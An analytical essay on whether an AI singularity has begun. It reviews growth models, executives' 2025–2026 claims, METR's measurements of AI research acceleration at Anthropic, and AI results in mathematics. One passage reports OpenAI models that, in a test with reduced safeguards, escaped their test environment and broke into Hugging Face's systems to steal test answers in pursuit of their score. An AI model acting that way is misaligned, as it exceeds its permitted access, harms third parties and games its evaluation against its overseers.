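| Sum of the lengths | infinite | about 100.6 |
| Sum of the gains | infinite | infinite |
| Infinity at a finite date? | no | yes |

If both loops start from 1, the first reaches a number with 620 digits by t = 2.1. The second has gained only about 516 by t = 100, barely half a time unit before it becomes infinite. The first loop is far ahead until the last instant, but only the second has a mathematical singularity, because its rounds shorten very slightly faster, even though each round achieves far less.

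Ord explains this by the slope of the curve, which is the gain in a round divided by the time the round takes. For A to become infinite at a finite date, the slope has to grow without limit before that date, which can happen only if the rounds get shorter. This is hard to see in continuous equations because they don't distinguish a bigger gain from a shorter round. Once we include generation time, growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite becomes the normal case rather than a narrow exception.

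An AI agent can already complete some rounds in seconds by redesigning the software around it, such as its prompts and tools. Ord argues that such loops cover only a small part of AI research and would soon run out of improvements if the model itself stayed the same. Better training methods take months, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades.

Forethought had also recognised that training each new system could take months, and that a fixed amount of computing limits how many experiments can run at once. It proposed that better algorithms would overcome both obstacles by progressively speeding up experiments and training. If each round were 10 per cent shorter than the last, the total time would be finite, but every round would have to shrink by that proportion, including those that already took less than a second.

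### Research that won't divide

In Jones's equation, adding researchers always shortens a round. Each doubling of L multiplies progress by the same factor, so enough researchers could make A rise as fast as we like. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks this implausible. No number of engineers joining a robot factory today could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, and some of these steps must wait for others.

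AI research has the same problem. Many calculations in a training run depend on earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once without making each one faster. A million artificial researchers also have to combine their results and avoid repeating one another's work.

Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning whatever lets researchers divide work and recombine it, such as systems that coordinate teams of AI agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the usual conclusion about an explosion still holds. If it improves more slowly, but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

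This weakens the argument from past growth. If software has improved more slowly than research effort has grown, there is no explosion in Trammell's model. But if software has improved faster, as Forethought found, any of the three outcomes is still possible.

AI agents doing research may be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and read one another's records instantly. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time improvement. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the group size at which extra agents stop helping. This test would be useful because his three outcomes depend on a quantity that has barely been studied.

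### What survives a change of measure

All these results depend on the choice of a quantity A. If one researcher uses A and another uses B = log A, the same progress follows different equations. Chess players use a logarithmic scale like B when they rate players by Elo instead of by odds of winning.

| Equation for A | Equation for B = log A | What A does | What B does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A′ = A | B′ = 1 | grows exponentially | rises in a straight line |
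| A′ = A log A | B′ = B | grows doubly exponentially | grows exponentially |
| A′ = A² | B′ = e^B | infinite at t* | infinite at t* |

Changing the measure therefore changes whether the growth counts as exponential or faster than exponential, but the growth still becomes infinite on the same date. Ord calls two measures similar if one grows without limit whenever the other does. Researchers who use similar measures can disagree about the shape of the curve but must agree about whether and when it becomes infinite. In the version with rounds, the choice of measure doesn't affect the length of the rounds.

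If two measures are not similar, one can become infinite while the other stays finite. In the earlier reliability example, the number of tasks attempted per failure followed A′ = A², which satisfies the blow-up condition, but at t* the machine merely stopped making mistakes. Engineers use a measure of this kind, the mean time between failures.

Ord extends the warning to measures of computing. Even a machine with unlimited computing might do badly at work that can't be checked automatically, because much recent progress in AI came from training on tasks that can. He also doubts that a self-improvement loop would produce an infinite time between failures, since time between failures measures how long a machine can work without a mistake, not how fast it works.

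Kendiukhov distinguished a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which it approaches infinity within a finite time. He preferred the strong definition because a quantity that goes to infinity passes every threshold, so nobody has to choose one. But this holds only for thresholds on the same scale. A machine could have an infinite time between failures and still be worse than people at most things, so meeting the strong condition on one measure doesn't imply meeting the weak condition on another.

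### Testing for blow-up

If the condition for blow-up is exact, it should be testable, and *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proposes a test. It measures the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when capability rises by 1 per cent. If progress follows A′ = kAʳ, that percentage is about r. Researchers would estimate r by plotting the logarithm of the rate against the logarithm of capability over a moving window of data and measuring the slope.

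A slope above 1 by more than the statistical error would be evidence of runaway growth. If the test finds no such slope, and improvement also stays below a limit calculated from electrical power, cooling, memory and data transfer, Jafari and colleagues would "certify" that no blow-up can occur.

This is more definite than most accounts of the Singularity, since it names data, a calculation and a result that would count against the claim. But failing to find a slope above 1 does not show that the slope is 1 or less. Jafari and colleagues give a formula for how much data the test needs. If the scatter in the logged rates is as large as the spread in the logged capabilities, detecting a slope of 1.1 takes about 620 independent measurements, with the usual 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and 20 per cent chance of missing the effect. Detecting a slope of 1.01 takes about 62,000. Fewer or noisier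 data make the test more likely to miss a slope above 1, which makes this part of the certificate easier to obtain. Jafari and colleagues also give a stricter rule, under which even a high estimate of the slope must be no more than 1.

The slope also depends on the measure. Moving the zero of the scale changes it, although Jafari and colleagues maintain that it stays the same under a wide range of rescalings. Suppose capability grows exponentially, so that the slope is exactly 1, and we add 10 points to every score. A system that scored 10 now scores 20. When it improves to 20.2, a rise of 1 per cent, its original score has risen from 10 to 10.2, and the rate of improvement, which is proportional to the original score, has risen by 2 per cent. The slope is now 2, although the machine is the same and exponential growth never becomes infinite in a finite time.

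Their own standard scale is also a problem, because it measures how far a system's errors on a set of tests remain above the lowest possible level. If errors can't fall below that level, the scale has a maximum, so capability can't become infinite on it. That leaves only their second kind of singularity, in which the rate of improvement becomes infinite at a finite level of capability.

Ord's objection applies even to perfect data on a perfect scale, because the blow-up condition concerns every level of A up to infinity and any set of measurements covers only a finite range. Consider three processes that start at 1 and follow A′ = A² until A reaches 1,000, at t = 0.999. After that, the first continues in the same way and becomes infinite at t = 1, the second grows exponentially, and the third levels off. The slope is 2 in all three until t = 0.999, so no test on data up to that point could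 distinguish them.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose A′ is the square root of A until A reaches 1,000, at about t = 61, and is then proportional to A². During the first period, the slope is a half and growth is slower than exponential, but A becomes infinite at about t = 93.

The limit based on power and data transfer restricts how much computing the machines can do, but a more capable machine might get more improvement out of each calculation. To rule out blow-up, Jafari and colleagues still have to estimate how the improvement per calculation changes with capability and extend that estimate to infinity.

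The two sides largely agree on the mathematics. Jafari and colleagues prove that blow-up follows if, at every level of capability beyond some point, the rate of improvement stays above a suitable multiple of capability raised to some power greater than 1. Ord would accept that, but he argues that extending a limited range of data to every higher level requires assuming a formula. He treats a slope above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and a slope below 1 as some evidence against one. He would also look at how the slope is changing and how far the generation time can fall.

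I expect this to disappoint anyone who wants to announce a mathematical singularity from a graph, but narrower claims can still be tested. For example, we can test whether A follows this hyperbola until it reaches 1,000, or whether the hyperbola fits better than an exponential over the next two years.

Rising growth rates are not enough either. Ord points out that if a measure grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the one after, and so on, it would roughly follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would increase more than a thousandfold in the first year but would never become infinite, although many people would suspect a hyperbola from the first three months.

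Random shocks make the curves even harder to tell apart. Kendiukhov added them to a process that follows A′ = kA², with the size of the shocks also rising as A². In one set of simulations, growth exploded after about 25 periods without shocks. With shocks, it exploded after roughly 26, 85 or 180 periods in different runs, and in some runs it had not exploded after 200. He also found that larger shocks could make hyperbolic growth look exponential, so failing to detect hyperbolic growth is weak evidence that it isn't happening.

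Generation time is easier to observe than how a growth curve behaves at infinity. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially the length of the main training run and of the later training on tasks with checkable answers. If generation times stopped getting shorter, that would be a specific reason to expect growth without blow-up, though somebody might later find a way to shorten them again.

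### How a real explosion might proceed

Ord considers it very unlikely that anyone can make generation times arbitrarily short. He therefore expects an intelligence explosion, if there is one, to go through several phases:

1. People do the research, and A grows exponentially at the pace they can manage.
2. AI does more and more of the work, the rounds shorten, and the growth rate rises. Growth in this phase is faster than exponential.
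3. The rounds reach their minimum length. If each still improves A by the same percentage, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
4. A approaches a ceiling and levels off, so the later part of the curve turns out to be an S-curve.

To illustrate how large the change could be, suppose, with invented numbers, that a round at first takes 13 weeks and every round improves A by 10 per cent. A then grows by about 46 per cent a year. Once AI starts to speed up the work, each round takes 10 per cent less time than the last, down to a minimum of one week. Reaching that minimum takes 25 rounds, or about 28 months, during which A rises almost elevenfold along a curve very close to a hyperbola. If the rounds had kept shrinking, A would have become infinite about two months later. With the minimum, it instead grows by 10 per cent a week, or about 140-fold a year.

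Someone who measured only the second phase could fit a hyperbola to it and get good predictions until the rounds stopped shortening. The hyperbola would also give a date for A to become infinite, which would be wrong because A never would. If each round added a fixed amount to A instead of a fixed percentage, the third phase would be a straight line.

Ord doesn't regard the absence of a blow-up as reassuring. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before. The curve would have the same shape, so a test for a mathematical singularity would not detect one. But safety researchers and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance, unless AI sped up their work as well.

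## 2025 and 2026: company leaders say it has begun

If Ord is right about the phases of an intelligence explosion, an early sign would be AI taking over research and shortening each round of improvement. In 2025 and 2026, several heads of AI companies said that the Singularity was close or had arrived. They didn't state it in terms of the share of research done by AI or a growth equation, so we have to infer what they meant from the rest of their statements.

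### The statements

| Date | Speaker | Claim | What it seems to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Elon Musk | "We are on the event horizon of the singularity" | People are at a point of no return |
| June 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" | People have passed that point |
| January 2026 | Musk | Much the same as in July | Not explained |
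| May 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | People are "in the foothills of the singularity" | It is close, or its first stage has begun |
| 22 July 2026 | Musk | "We are in the Singularity" | Not explained |
| 25 July 2026 | Altman | "we are now, like, in the singularity" | Not explained |
| October 2026 | Jack Clark, Anthropic | "The singularity is here" | AI is speeding up science as a whole |

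Klainerman quotes the two remarks from 2025, Shivam gives those from May and July 2026, and Marcus points out that Musk had already made the claim in January.

Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* is the longest statement by a chief executive, but it doesn't define the term either. His reference to an event horizon suggests a point of no return. He also describes a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, in which today's tools help people build better AI, but concedes that this differs from an AI system updating its own code with no human involved. Later he writes that the singularity happens "bit by bit" and that progress is exponential, "one smooth curve" that looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back.

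These ideas don't fit together well. A smooth exponential has no special point that could be the horizon. A point of no return also requires something people could do before it but not after, and Altman doesn't name anything. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceXAI supported the call, which suggests they think people still control at least the pace.

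Altman spoke more loosely on a podcast in July 2026. Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI* reports him saying that he and his colleagues used to discuss this moment over lunch, not very seriously, and were now living through it. Musk gave examples instead of a definition. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* says he pointed to AI systems that had hacked into outside computers and solved open problems in mathematics.

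Hassabis made the most cautious claim, but people interpreted it differently. Shivam reports that he described current AI agents as a dress rehearsal, while Live Science counts him among those who think the early stages have begun. Which reading is right depends on whether the lead-up to the singularity counts as part of it. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that human-level AI had effectively arrived, yet Știrile ProTV reports that he dismissed talk of the singularity as speculation. So even if people agreed that machines had reached the human level, they could still disagree about whether the singularity had begun.

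Only Clark gave a definition. He then told his audience at the International Monetary Fund's meeting to expect the whole pace of science to rise "in the coming years". People can check that prediction, although he didn't say how much the pace would rise or by when.

### What the researchers replied

Business Insider asked several researchers about Altman's claim, and Shivam summarises their answers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said he didn't believe the threshold had been met and doubted that Altman believed it either. A month earlier, Altman had said that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If the Singularity means AI doing the research, it is still in the future by Altman's own timetable.

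Yampolskiy, who had thought the singularity more likely than Walsh did, answered, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." This is consistent with his 2017 requirement that a machine get better at improving itself. Clark would say that the word means sufficiently rapid progress in science, so the two could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the singularity has begun.

Bostrom compared the present to falling into a black hole. In the fuller version in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he says that a traveller can cross the horizon while "everything still seems the same as before". The comparison undermines confident denials and confident announcements equally. Normal daily life wouldn't show that we are still outside the horizon, and nobody has a formula for locating Altman's horizon, as there is for a black hole of known mass. In a comment that is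 easier to test, Bostrom said he saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends.

James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, was the only one who agreed with Altman. He cited an incident OpenAI had disclosed days before. During a test of hacking ability, with safeguards deliberately reduced, OpenAI's models escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the test answers. Barrat took this as proof that AI had "slipped from our control".

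The break-in was serious, involving about 17,600 actions over several days. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that it showed incompetent security, and Marcus stressed that a person at OpenAI had started the test. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also at Cambridge, noted that the models never stopped pursuing the score they had been told to maximise. Loss of control is also a separate matter from growth in intelligence, since a computer virus with no intelligence can escape its author and a superintelligence could in principle stay under control.

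### Task lengths

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of AI progress. METR times human experts on software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI system, and works out the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that most tests become useless once AI systems ace them, and that scores on a harder test can't be compared with the old ones. Human working time avoids this problem by putting easy and hard tests on one scale.

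Shivam reports that task length rose from about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, to about 12 hours in early 2026, a 180-fold increase, or seven and a half doublings in roughly two years. *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, compared with an average of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. The shorter doubling time is good evidence of acceleration, at least in software.

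It is weaker evidence about anything else. Marcus objected in *The latest AI scaling graph* that the time a person needs is a poor guide to how hard a problem is for a machine, and that succeeding half the time is a low standard. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person 14 and a half hours with 50 per cent success, but only tasks of about one hour with 80 per cent success.

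The measure also has a practical upper limit. Marcus describes one of the original problems, programming a payment system, which takes experts almost 24 hours. If few tasks are longer than that, an AI system that completes nearly all of them might have a time horizon of two days or two months, and METR could not tell which without writing longer tasks and paying people to do them.

### Code and productivity

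Executives often cite the share of code that AI writes. Shivam puts Anthropic's share at more than 80 per cent, while The Decoder puts it at more than 90. The Decoder also quotes an Anthropic employee who had written no code for about five months.

Crowcroft remarked that using tools to make better tools is as old as flint, and in computing as old as compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's code into machine instructions. Compilers have produced nearly all machine instructions for decades, yet nobody concluded that computers were programming themselves. The share of code written by AI therefore can't be the right test of whether AI is programming itself.

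What matters for self-improvement is how much faster the research goes. Estimates for Anthropic vary widely.

| What people estimated | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Staff's own productivity with the best internal model, October 2026 | about 12 |
| Code per developer, second quarter of 2026 | 8 |
| Output with the Mythos Preview model, median of a staff survey, March 2026 | 4 |
| Researchers' output, calculated from the eightfold rise in code | 2.3 to 2.9 |
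| Speed at which Anthropic's models improve, since October 2025 | 1.9 |

The rows cover different dates and use different baselines, but most of the gap arises because writing code is only part of a researcher's job. METR (2026) assumed that coding had taken half of the working time and that output depends equally on code and on everything else. Under those assumptions, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. That multiplier is lower if AI mostly speeds up unimportant code. Anthropic itself called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", according to The Decoder.

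Staff estimates are even less reliable. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the twelvefold figure very weak evidence because people had answered informal polls with little thought. In a survey of AI users by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

### A threshold with a number

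The last row of the table comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks inside the company with access to internal data and unreleased models. They used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score, and compared how fast the score grew before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8.

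Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to such tests than other companies' models. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look high. Overall, METR judged that the rate of progress had doubled, but said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising.

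METR ruled out faster growth in computing as the cause and guessed that AI produced about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If this means 80 per cent of the extra speed, then the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one, and AI multiplied that by about 1.6.

The difference between 1.6 and 2 matters because Anthropic had set itself a threshold of 2. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. This is far more definite than anything the executives said about the Singularity, because it is a specific number for a specific quantity. Reaching it would also have consequences for Anthropic, including stronger security and monitoring.

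People still disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. The company said in August 2026 that its models had not. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models already had. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the threshold looked crossed. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest released model didn't meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, in papers for its stock-market listing, the company announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models", as quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

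This is sensible for a safety rule, since a company that waited for proof might act too late, but it is weaker as a statement of fact because it presents a forecast as something that has happened. Outsiders also can't check it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

Before October 2025 the index rose roughly in a straight line, and afterwards the line was about twice as steep. Runaway growth would require the slope to keep increasing, and a single change of slope can't show that it will.

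### Machines that do the research

Recursive self-improvement without human direction is a stricter condition, and the evidence on it is clearer. METR found that Anthropic's researchers used AI mainly as an assistant. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, responding in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

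AI does very well at some parts of the work. Shivam reports that in an Anthropic test of speeding up training code, Mythos Preview averaged about a 52-fold speedup and a skilled human about a fourfold one. But Anthropic set the goal in advance, and it acknowledged that models still had large gaps in judgement when choosing their own goals.

According to Shivam, a team of AI agents in a second Anthropic experiment closed 97 per cent of the gap between a weak result and the best possible one on a safety problem. Two researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. The experiment had the same limitation as the first, because people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. Klainerman considers this the essential difference. In his view, improving components under human direction is far from a process that keeps itself going, much as chemists can make many of the parts of a living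 cell without making a cell.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimated in September 2026 that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On that estimate, each improvement in Yudkowsky's chain reaction currently leads to between 0.1 and 0.2 further improvements, and the reaction needs at least one to keep going. Naam also saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating, but METR's report has since weakened that part of the argument.

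Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes the two sides of the argument. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that progress had accelerated but that each further unit required more resources, and concluded that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answered that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at addition to solving a famous open problem in about three years.

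The time between models might help settle this, since blow-up requires the rounds of improvement to keep getting shorter. Forbes's figures, which Shivam quotes, show gaps of 444, 186 and 73 days between Anthropic's leading models, and an average of about 60 days during 2026. The first two drops were each more than half and the last was less than a fifth, so the gap may be approaching a minimum. But companies decide when to release a model and what to call it, so release dates are a poor measure of how long a training run takes.

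### Mathematics

The most dramatic acceleration is in mathematics. Shivam reports that in July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 model helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old open problem. In September as many as 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents together solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Klainerman reports that in October OpenAI released hundreds more AI-generated manuscripts at once, and he accepts that many of the results are correct.

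These results are harder to dismiss than a test score, because nobody designed the problems with AI in mind and some had gone unsolved for generations. But they all come from one field, where a computer can check the answers. Klainerman adds that mathematicians also invent concepts and decide which questions are worth asking, which a list of solved problems leaves out. Mathematics is the best case so far for Clark's claim about science as a whole. Comparable results in biology or materials science would be stronger evidence, because experiments there take time no matter how fast the AI is.

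### The definitions against the evidence

Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019) tried to reduce the question to one number in *The Advent of Technological Singularity*. They listed nine abilities, such as learning and creativity, and seven achievements, such as Deep Blue's victory at chess. They assigned subjective probabilities, combined them with Bayes' theorem, and averaged the nine results to get 83 per cent. Any ability without evidence counted as 50 per cent, so the score would have been 50 per cent with no evidence at all. Taking each definition separately is more informative.

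| Definition | December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Partly met | Faster progress in software, mathematics and Anthropic's models; no measured speed-up of science as a whole |
| Prediction limit | Untestable as stated | Nobody has said whose forecasts must fail, or on which questions |
| Recursive self-improvement without human direction | Not met | People still steer most of the work at Anthropic |
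| Superintelligence | Not met | AI is far ahead of people in some fields and behind in others |
| Economic threshold | Not met | World output grows by about 3 per cent a year, against a threshold of 20 or 30 |
| Blow-up | Untestable | Every measured value is finite, as it would be on any date before a blow-up |
| Physical ceiling | Not met | Chips are about 116 doublings below the limit on computing speed |

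Readers are most likely to dispute the superintelligence row. AI now surpasses nearly everyone at proving theorems and at many kinds of programming. But the definition requires it to be far ahead in practically every intellectual task. Live Science reported that in July 2026 the best AI system scored 30.2 per cent on a test of learning unfamiliar skills from visual puzzles, on which people score close to 100 per cent. That figure may already be out of date, but even writers who expect superintelligence very soon treat it as a forecast. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

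A reader could reasonably count the condition of accelerating change as fully met, since Kurzweil's version requires only that technology speed up. But he expected this in every decade, so meeting the condition in 2026 would not show that the singularity began that year.

### An event or a period?

Building Good's first ultraintelligent machine or Walsh's machine that redesigns itself would be an event, which either happens or doesn't. "We are in the Singularity" describes a period, as Kurzweil's book did. It is reasonable to use the term for a period, since the Industrial Revolution was one too.

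If a period has no stated beginning and is supposed to feel normal, evidence can support the claim that it has begun but can't weaken it. Fortune (2026) contrasted Kurzweil's unmistakable break with Altman's transformation, which begins while people remain in control and daily life goes on. Each new AI ability can count as another sign that this transformation has begun, but a quiet year doesn't count against it, because Altman said that living through it would probably feel "manageable".

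Altman's smooth curve makes this problem worse. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that feeling we are at a critical moment is not evidence that we are, because people would feel that way at every point on an exponential curve. If being on that curve is enough to put us in the Singularity, we were also in it in 1996.

Altman did make predictions that could fail. He expected systems that produce new insights to arrive in 2026, and the results in mathematics bear this out. He also said that robots that do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. But he never said he would withdraw the word "singularity" if the robots were late.

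Seth thinks we could identify the Singularity only in hindsight. That alone wouldn't make the claim that it has begun meaningless. Economists usually announce the start of a recession months after it began, but people who say "we are in a recession" can still be shown to be wrong because economists have published their criteria. Clark could publish criteria for his version of the Singularity too. He told the IMF that research productivity had been falling for half a century while the number of researchers grew. He could name several sciences outside mathematics and computing, and agree that if their research productivity was still falling in 2030, the Singularity had not begun in 2026.
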